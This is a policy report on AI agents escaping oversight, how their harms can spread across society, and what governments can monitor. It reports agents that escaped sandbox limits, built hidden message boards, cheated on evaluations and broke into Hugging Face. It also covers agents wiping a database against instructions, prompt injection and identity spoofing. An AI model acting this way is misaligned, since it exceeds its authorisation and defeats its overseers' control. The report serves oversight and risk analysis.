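# Ungoverned behaviour of AI agents as a society-wide risk: what governments can monitor and how they can respond

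## AI agents, oversight and the meaning of a society-wide risk

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, with limited human supervision, by using tools such as web browsers, program code and payment services. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent keeps looking things up, sending messages, changing files and spending money until it finishes the task or something stops it. Companies and public bodies use agents so that people don't have to do this work themselves, but those people then no longer see each step. Between May and September 2026, leading AI developers disclosed a series of events in which their agents had acted beyond approved limits. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) says that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated the largest of these events as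 an early warning of loss of human control.

### How an agent works through a task

An office worker might, for example, ask a scheduling assistant to find an hour next week when the worker and two suppliers can meet. The program around the AI model sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model, which is software trained on large amounts of text, writes a plan to read the calendar, propose times and send invitations. It then produces a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it, in this case "read calendar, Monday to Friday".

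The model cannot open a calendar by itself. The surrounding program reads the tool call, runs it and adds the result to the model's input. Tuesday and Thursday are free, so the next tool call is an email to the suppliers. One supplier cannot do Tuesday, so the agent books Thursday. This loop of planning, calling a tool and processing the result repeats until the model outputs a report of success or a request for human help, or reaches a preset limit.

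Bigger agents run the same loop with more parts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists memory, outside data sources and planning workflows among these parts. Some agents also create sub-agents and give them some of the work.

There is no sharp line between agents and other AI. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the time of GPT-4, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It rises with the difficulty of the system's goal, the complexity of its surroundings, its ability to adapt, and how far it can work without help. The European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition, though the EU AI Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models still apply to agents.

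### Permissions, credentials and the people behind an agent

What a tool call can do depends on the agent's permissions and credentials. A permission is an action the surrounding systems allow the agent to take, such as reading one calendar or sending mail from one account. A credential is a secret key or token the agent uses to prove its identity to a service, so anyone who steals it can act as the agent.

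Organisations often give AI agents more access than they need. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They also warn about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result after it is out of date. They recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and only the access its task requires. They also want humans to monitor agents live and be able to interrupt them, approve important decisions in advance, and audit and reverse actions afterwards.

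An agent may have technical permission to do something that nobody responsible for it has authorised. Bouke audited 22 publicly documented incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent produced or attempted an effect outside the scope its operator had sanctioned. In 20 of the 22, the environment allowed the effect to happen. This proportion may be inflated, since blocked attempts are less likely to be reported publicly. Even so, it suggests that what the environment allows matters about as much as what the agent is inclined to do.

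Several parties decide what an agent can access. In Shavit and colleagues' scheduling example, OpenAI is the developer because it built the model. OpenAI and the company that made the scheduling app share the role of deployer because they run the system together. The office worker who sets the goal is the user. The EU divides the roles differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page that reproduces the AI Act's definitions, says a "provider" develops a system or model and markets it under its own name, while a "deployer" uses the system under its own authority for more than personal purposes. Under these definitions, the app company would probably be a provider and the office worker's employer the deployer. In plain usage, the developer builds the model and the deployer is the organisation that puts an agent based on it to work.

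When a long chain of parties is involved in an AI agent's actions, each can easily blame the others for harm. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to make purchases, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent.

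### When behaviour is ungoverned

Agent behaviour is ungoverned if no responsible party has authorised it, if none is watching it, or if none can promptly stop it. Each of these failures can occur without the others.

AI agents can take actions that nobody authorised. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a coding system that wiped an entire production database, the live data a business runs on, even though its instructions explicitly ruled out any changes.

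*Nobody is watching.* Suppose that an agent approving payments splits the work among sub-agents, each with its own log, and nobody monitors them. Every payment may be correct, but nobody would notice an incorrect one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see such chains of delegation, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

*Nobody can stop it quickly.* In one of the agencies' scenarios, a small flaw causes several linked agents to replan and hand each other unclear subtasks until they strain the whole system. If an operator switched off one agent, the rest would keep running.

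Lack of oversight is less alarming than the other two failures, and it matters mostly because it delays their discovery. Much harmless software runs with nobody watching it, and a government that treated every unwatched agent as a danger would have little time for anything else.

Deliberate misuse is a different problem. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, lists people's intentional use of AI for harm separately from AI systems that misbehave. An agent that writes fraudulent emails for a fraudster is doing what its user authorised, and the police can pursue the user. The categories overlap when an attacker hijacks somebody else's agent, because the attacker intends the harm but the agent's deployer did not authorise it. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will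 read. For example, a phishing email could lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the first hours of such an incident, an investigator may be unable to tell a hijacked agent from one that misbehaved on its own.

Ordinary software faults are also easier to reproduce and fix, because a conventional program with a bug will usually make the same mistake on the same input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that agents may take different actions even when the prompts look identical. An agent can also work around obstacles to its goal, so one told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they force a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. Agents can still suffer plain faults, which Stix and colleagues call "pure malfunctions" and distinguish from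 misalignment, where the system pursues something other than what people intended.

### Competing definitions of loss of control

Laws, company policies and scientific reports do not all use "loss of control" in the same sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines it narrowly as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording and specifies that people may cede control passively as well as lose it to a system that actively undermines them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that passive loss can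 occur when competitive pressure and trust in AI lead people to delegate important decisions.

Broader definitions include events that have already happened. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further and includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Stix and colleagues, who collected these definitions, show that the choice of definition can determine whether an incident counts as loss of control. The deleted database counts under the EU code because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because people regained control easily.

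Apollo Research's answer was to split the term into degrees. Stix and colleagues went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and judged 12 of them concrete enough to price. They placed the 12 on a graph with two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They arrived at these categories:

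- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is a loss of about $1.4 billion. The figure comes from a threshold of $1 billion that US agencies set in 2011 for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
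- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The graph is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used the same estimate of economic loss for both axes, so the plot cannot separate a costly event that ends quickly from an equally costly one that lasts. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, so none of them is a deviation, the only degree that anyone has seen in practice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* later restates bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence, which is hard to reconcile with the original wording, "difficult to contain". Stix and colleagues also call the boundaries inexact. The vocabulary is still useful because, according to Apollo Research's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), people who don't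 distinguish between the degrees risk overreacting to minor failures and preparing too little for serious ones.

Others reserve the term for catastrophes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses it only where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, because such events call for a different kind of urgency. That definition suits disaster response planning better than early warning, since a government that watched only for irrecoverable events would have nothing to count until very late. A middle definition works better for early warning, in which loss of control is a state where an AI system acts outside its limits and the people responsible cannot readily stop or reverse what it does. The deleted database would qualify only if restoring it had proved slow or impossible.

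### Systemic risk and society-wide risk

A single loss of control may harm only one company. A risk is society-wide if its harm would reach many organisations, sectors or countries at once and exceed what those directly affected can handle. This report avoids the term "systemic risk" because it already has other meanings.

In finance, the EU regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the real economy. Any type of financial intermediary or market may be systemically important to some degree. The AI Act instead ties the term to a kind of model. The European Commission describes it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a large effect on the EU market or on society and can spread through the value chain. High-impact capabilities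 are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term differently, for risks that result from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy.

These meanings can lead to different judgements of the same event. Suppose thousands of agents built on a cheap model of average ability all mishandle the same payment message on the same morning. A financial supervisor would recognise a systemic risk at once. It would be hard to call it one under the AI Act's definition, because the harm came from the number of agents and how they were connected, and had little to do with advanced capabilities.

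### How widely agents are in use

The best recent adoption figures come from a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which Jackson cites. Almost a quarter of responding firms reported using agents "at least moderately", but only one in five said it had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

Deloitte surveyed only companies that already use AI, so the share across all companies is probably lower. The survey excludes households, government offices and the developers' own laboratories, where some of the 2026 incidents began. "Moderately" is imprecise, since a firm with one agent that drafts minutes and a firm with a thousand that approve payments could both give that answer. The two figures also cannot be used to work out how many firms use agents without mature governance, because they do not show which firms gave both answers. Larger numbers usually measure something else. For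 example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* figure of almost one billion people who use general-purpose AI includes everyone who only chats with it.

To assess a society-wide risk, it would be useful to know how many agents share a model, what permissions they hold and which sectors they work in. The Deloitte figures include none of this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, but do not give a count. They advise organisations in the same guidance to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

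### The government bodies involved

A public response to ungoverned agents has four steps: detect the behaviour, interpret it, decide what to do, and act. Different kinds of organisation tend to work on different steps.

| Kind of body | What it works with | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI institutes | Tests of models and agents | Detect, interpret |
| Cyber agencies | Intrusions, software weaknesses, technical alerts | Detect, act |
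| Foresight units | Early signs of change, scenarios | Interpret |
| Regulators | Legal duties, company reports, orders | Decide, act |
| Emergency planners | Continuity of power, health care, payments and other services | Act |

Cyber agencies were early to address agents specifically. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance with its partners on 1 May, before most of the year's disclosures. Among regulators, the European Commission described its thinking on agents as preliminary in an undated list of answers to common questions. Its AI Office, which helps supervise AI models and systems, was monitoring developments and had invited bids for work on testing the safety and security of agents. National market surveillance authorities share enforcement of the AI Act, so even within the EU, one body may have to pass a signal to another before anyone can use a legal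 power.

Emergency planners prepare for types of event, as the US Department of Homeland Security did in its 2011 assessment of floods, earthquakes, cyberattacks and other hazards. An AI agent failure might first appear to them as a power cut or a payment outage, with the cause still unknown.

The first evidence of ungoverned agent behaviour is usually in the logs of a developer or deployer, outside government. The quickest remedy is usually outside government too, because the organisation that issued an agent's credentials is normally the one that can revoke them.

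## How the behaviour of single agents can add up to widespread harm

Most faults in an AI agent harm only one organisation. The harm reaches a whole society only when many agents fail at once, one failure triggers others, agents act together, the behaviour spreads to new systems, or small harms accumulate. Depending on which of these happens, people have between a few seconds and several years to intervene.

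### Correlated failure

A thousand agents that share a model, a tool or an input may all make the same mistake in the same minute, whereas a thousand office workers will make different mistakes on different days. This happens because a faulty update or a misleading document reaches all the agents, and they process it in similar ways.

A formula from basic statistics shows how much this matters. Let N be the number of agents, p the probability that any one of them fails on a given day, and r the correlation between any two agents, from 0 if they fail independently to 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number of failures per day is then:

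Var = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent agents. The part inside the brackets accounts for agents failing together. Each agent could fail with any of N − 1 others, and r measures how strongly their failures are linked. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day is from the average.

Suppose that there are 1,000,000 agents and each has a 0.001 chance of failing per day. These numbers are illustrative. The average is 1,000 failures a day whatever the correlation, but the days look very different:

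| Correlation r | Typical variation around 1,000 failures a day |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 32 |
| 0.0001 | about 320 |
| 0.01 | about 3,200 |
| 1 | about 32,000 |

With independent agents, there are between 900 and 1,100 failures almost every day, and organisations can staff their help desks for that. If the agents are fully correlated, there are no failures on 999 days in 1,000, and all one million agents fail together on the remaining day. Anyone watching only the daily count would probably think the second group was safer until the day it failed. The table also shows that even a tiny r can matter, because the formula multiplies it by the number of agents.

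The argument that shared models create this kind of risk predates AI agents. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised it in 2021, showing that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off once everyone uses it, because the errors coincide. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee, applies the argument to agents. In the paper's model, agents that use the same AI model share an exposure that adding more agents cannot dilute. The paper is preliminary, and its parameters are illustrative.

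In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They subtracted the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainders across the 21 pairs of models. Averaging these remainders across more models could not bring the variance below 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. If the models had been independent, the variance would have shrunk towards zero. Pairs of more capable models were also more strongly correlated.

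Ross and colleagues then let language models trade in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the models' share of trading grew. In a second version, every agent received the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline, and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

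This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow instructions. Each condition also ran only three times. Still, the result suggests that the same correlation can help or harm, depending on whether the shared information is right.

The best time to interrupt a correlated failure is before its trigger reaches every agent. For example, a developer could give a new model version to one agent in a hundred and wait a day before giving it to the rest. Once every agent has a faulty version, it may be too late to contain the failure.

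### Whether different models fail differently

One objection is that deployers don't all use the same model. If a bank, a hospital and a power company buy from different developers, a trigger that breaks one agent should leave the others working.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on right answers. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, so buying from different companies helps a little. However, more accurate models made more similar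 mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Ross and colleagues found that sharing a provider had no significant effect, but 21 pairs are too few to rule out a small effect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also made similar errors on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

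Different models can also depend on the same tools. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, lists weaknesses that could affect nearly all agents in a short time, such as a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. It also notes that each provider has several model families with different failure modes, which limits correlated failure within that provider.

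The objection is stronger for permissions, because differences in what agents are able to do may keep harm local even where differences between their models do not. Two agents might misread the same forged invoice, but if one can pay it and the other can only forward it to an accountant, only the first causes a loss. Wrong answers on a test are also not harmful actions, and none of these studies observed deployed agents failing together.

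### Cascades and the flash crash of 2010

In a cascade, each agent responds to the inputs it receives, often sensibly, and its response creates a problem for the next agent. This can happen even when the agents have nothing in common. The best documented cascade among automated systems is the flash crash in US financial markets on 6 May 2010, which involved trading programs far simpler than today's AI agents.

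Prices had already been falling that day. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official account from the US securities regulator, major indices were more than 4% down before the crash began. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official timeline at length. In Eastern time, the main steps were:

1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
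2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, took many of the contracts at first. So did arbitrageurs, who sold shares and index funds at the same time to profit from the price difference. This carried the selling pressure into the share market.
3. Buyers ran out. Orders to buy E-minis had stood at about 100,000 contracts in the morning. They fell to 15,000 by 2:40 and to about 1,000 some four minutes later, and the price dropped by more than 5%.
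4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.
5. Many individual shares kept falling, because the firms that normally bought them had pulled back. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
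6. By 3:08, E-mini prices were nearly back to where they had been before the drop, and most shares had recovered.

The figures for buy orders come from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC official (Berman, 2010). He said firms pulled back because their systems had reached preset limits on risk and losses, and because staff could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of a data fault. It was prudent for a single firm to stop trading, but when many firms did so within minutes, hardly anyone was left to buy.

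The flash crash did not require a malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern as on the previous three days. Intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a much larger sale for long. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official report, long-term sellers had sold about 80,000 contracts net by 2:45, while long-term buyers had bought only about 50,000.

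CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter and change their orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing fits its account. The fund's program, which was the original cause, sold more than half of its contracts between the pause and 2:51, while the price was rising. A few seconds for orders to collect were apparently enough to break the cycle in that market, even though the selling continued.

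Some details are still in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a data company, Nanex, which argued that the fund's program never placed orders for immediate sale, and other researchers who found that half of its orders were for immediate sale. Regulators also took almost five months to explain an event that lasted about half an hour, releasing their final findings on 30 September, according to the futures regulator's web page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Berman said that it took three months just to assemble the share-trading data, because each exchange kept its records in a different format.

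Language-model agents could pass on failures in a similar way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists two conditions that make this easier: agents tend to treat requests from other agents as authorised, and often no single record shows how a task moved between them.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from a live experiment. Six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, were given their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat platform Discord. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In the last of the paper's eleven cases of failure, which took place after the two weeks had ended, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, invented an emergency about a dangerous man and told Ash to warn as many contacts as possible. Ash emailed its full mailing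 list, and within minutes several recipients had written to the researcher to ask what was going on. The warning spread no further because the recipients were people who questioned it, but other agents with permission to act might have passed it on.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues chose the most revealing ones and did not try to estimate failure rates.

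### Coordination and collusion

Agents can coordinate by exchanging messages or by adapting to each other's behaviour. For example, two pricing agents might each learn that the other will match any price cut. Both then keep their prices high without being told to collude or ever being in contact, which economists call tacit collusion.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which agents trading electricity in a smart grid tacitly collude, and another in which they herd and make prices swing. These scenarios help to identify what could go wrong but are not evidence that it does. Tacit collusion is hard to interrupt because there are no messages to block, and a regulator would have to recognise it from the prices.

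Coordination through messages is easier to observe. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's posts with a comment and a new question. The exchange was still running after at least nine days. By then, the agents had designed a procedure for coordinating with each other, and Flux had set up a recurring job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash. The researcher had asked for none of this. However, it took four attempts to produce this result, and an earlier conversation between the two agents ended on its own after about six minutes.

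The same experiment produced useful coordination. One agent flagged a researcher's request to another agent as manipulation, and the two agreed on a safety policy. A blanket ban on communication between agents would have prevented this coordination as well.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had an unauthorised message board, which gave defenders something concrete to find and shut down. The evidence that agents can coordinate without human direction is so far fairly strong, but the evidence for tacit collusion, in which they coordinate without communicating, is still mostly theoretical.

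### Spread to new systems

In the fourth route, behaviour spreads like an infection. An agent gains access to a system, or influence over another agent, and passes on whatever caused its own behaviour, such as a hidden instruction, a stolen credential or a copy of its software. Each affected system then does the same.

A problem that spreads from system to system can grow exponentially until something stops it if each affected system passes it on to more than one other on average. Below that threshold, it dies out without intervention. Nagaraj and Lee derive a threshold of this kind for networks of agents. They add that separating the agents' technical connections may not be enough to stop the spread if a compromised agent can also persuade others to do what it asks.

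Above the threshold, the response lag becomes very important. This is the total time from the start of the behaviour to the moment an intervention takes effect, so it includes the hours before anyone notices. During the lag, the harm grows by this factor:

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose that the number of affected systems doubles every six hours. With a lag of 72 hours, it doubles 12 times, and one affected system becomes 4,096. With a lag of 24 hours, it doubles four times, and one becomes 16. Acting two days earlier therefore reduces the number of affected systems by a factor of 256. Slowing the spread also helps. If the number doubled every 12 hours instead, one affected system would become 64 after 72 hours.

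Growth in a real outbreak levels off as the remaining vulnerable systems become harder to find, as owners fix weaknesses and cancel credentials, or as the agents run short of computing power. If only 5,000 systems were vulnerable in the first example, a standard model of limited growth would put the number after 72 hours at about 2,250. The simple doubling formula is therefore most useful for the early phase, which is also when intervention is easiest.

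Shapira and colleagues' experiment gives mixed evidence on whether agents pass on harmful instructions. One researcher tried to start a worm, a program or message that makes each recipient send it on. He gave an agent a fake system announcement containing hidden instructions for any other agent that read it. The agent decoded the text, identified it as an attempt to steal data and did not publish it. It also rejected instructions hidden in an image.

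A slower approach worked better. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added invented holidays with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. The problem could spread this way, although the experiment did not show a chain of infected agents. The researcher's control depended on the shared document. If the owner had removed the link or blocked outside edits, the researcher would have lost control of every agent that relied on it.

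### Slow accumulation of harm and dependence

Some harms are too small for most people to report. If a million agents each overcharged customers by a total of 50 cents a day, customers would lose about $180 million a year, but few would bother to complain. The same can happen with biased decisions, wasted computing power or small errors in public records.

In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep an eye on a file. Ash started two background programs with no end point and reported that the setup was complete. A nine-day conversation between Ash and another agent, Flux, used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), which is roughly the length of a short novel and costs little. The amount matters less than the fact that the agents turned brief requests into permanent activity, which their owners had no particular reason to look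 for.

Hiring is a more serious example. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms that each picked a model at random, around 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Part of this difference is legitimate, since good screening tools should agree on who is unqualified. But if the models share a mistake, every firm can wrongly reject the same applicant, and no single firm's records would show the pattern.

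Dependence on agents builds up in a similar way. An office that hands its invoices to agents may stop training people to process them. This saves money every year, but it leaves nobody who knows the manual procedure when an outage comes. A correlated failure, in which agents at many offices fail at once, would then do far more damage than it would have done when staff could still take over.

Darius and colleagues distinguish such gradual erosion from sudden disasters like a blackout, and point to social media and political polarisation as a precedent. That comparison is suggestive at best, because social media is a different technology. Of the five routes, this one leaves the most time to act, and organisations could interrupt it at almost any point by auditing samples of small decisions or practising work without the agents. Action is also easiest to put off here, because the erosion never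 suddenly becomes an emergency.

### Human checks and existing safeguards

Even if agents fail in similar ways, people might catch the failures before they spread. Shapira and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this. Most agents asked for detailed instructions instead of working independently. In one case, a researcher spent more than an hour getting an agent called Ash to agree to leave its own server, and a single message from the owner reversed this.

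Human checks can fail because people stop paying attention or because they misread what the agents are doing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who approve an AI system's suggestions may eventually just rubber-stamp them. The conversation between the agents Ash and Flux went on for more than a week before an owner stepped in. Before that experiment, an owner had panicked and taken Flux down because the agents seemed to be in an endless loop, but a user had been prompting them every few messages.

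Speed also limits what human checks can do. In the flash crash, orders to buy E-minis fell from 15,000 contracts to about 1,000 in roughly four minutes, and people who noticed the danger mostly made it worse by withdrawing. Berman pointed out that shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% and then, a minute later, 36%, because too few people trusted the price enough to buy. Human checks are therefore most useful against single misbehaving agents and harm that builds up slowly, and least useful against fast cascades.

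The five-second pause showed that automatic safeguards can be fast enough, but it covered a market where all trading took place on one exchange. In the share market, firms and exchanges had their own pauses, which began at different times and followed different rules. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so nobody can see properly. Regulators later tested a uniform pause for individual shares.

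AI agents also have safeguards that work in one place and fail in another. When a researcher changed his display name to that of the owner of Ash, an AI agent, Ash noticed that the account number didn't match and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt, and it accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory and configuration files at his request.

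Nagaraj and Lee claim that no amount of monitoring can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. This follows partly from their model's assumption that a review can't stop an irreversible action in time. In practice, a bank can delay a large payment for an hour to give someone a chance to cancel it. Their point about incentives is more persuasive. A company that limits what its agents can do bears the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to everyone connected to it. Companies acting separately will therefore tend to spend too little on prevention, even if each understands the risk.

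## What the agent incidents of 2026 showed

The agent incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 are the best evidence so far of how long ungoverned behaviour can last before somebody notices it, tells the right people and stops it. None of them harmed a whole society, and most began in tests or training, before customers were using the agents.

The table covers the five cases with the clearest dates. Those for the Medicare case are in Australian time.

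| Case | Start | Discovery | Disclosure | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in OpenAI's own systems | 12 May | Late May, in part; alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | 5 August | An outage; agents gained access to 956 stored secrets |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki | By June | June, by the wiki's moderators | 7 September, in the press | Unwanted pages |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | 10 September to the agency; late September to the public | Agent saw non-public statistics and file names; no sign that it saw patient records |
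| Hugging Face | 11 July | Within days, by Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Anthropic agents at three organisations | April | By 30 July | 30 July | A harmful software package ran on 15 systems |

### Early signs at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July grew out of behaviour that had begun two months earlier. OpenAI was training several new models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's code can affect. In many of these runs, it had switched off internet access and communication between agents, but the agents could still install software through a shared package service called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent left a note in Artifactory asking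 other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, turning the service into an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff came across parts of this behaviour three times before the attack:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
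- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that they were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July.** Heavy agent activity had knocked out Artifactory late the previous day. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

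By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. Three days later, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the live servers behind its service.

OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts, so the failure was mostly in how people interpreted them. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a problem with the package service and did not notice that agents had caused it.

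Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of it while the first message board existed, so later runs would probably have shown the same habits. Somebody would have had to recognise the pattern and suspend all tests of that model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

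### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work alone. More than 50 found the message board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to send each other over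 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but took part anyway.

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, which had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Its staff then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands, so they switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

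Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and told the public on 16 July, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

The two companies linked the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents almost by accident. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems, where the agents had continued to gain access after the attack ended. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. This was how OpenAI learnt what its agents had done, nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems. It might have taken longer if Hugging Face had not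 kept good records.

Several things ended the attack. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, removed the agents from its systems and replaced the stolen credentials. Many of the agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many stopped at once. At OpenAI, responders stopped the evaluation, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down everything running on that family of models, but six days later it found another version still in use on its own computers.

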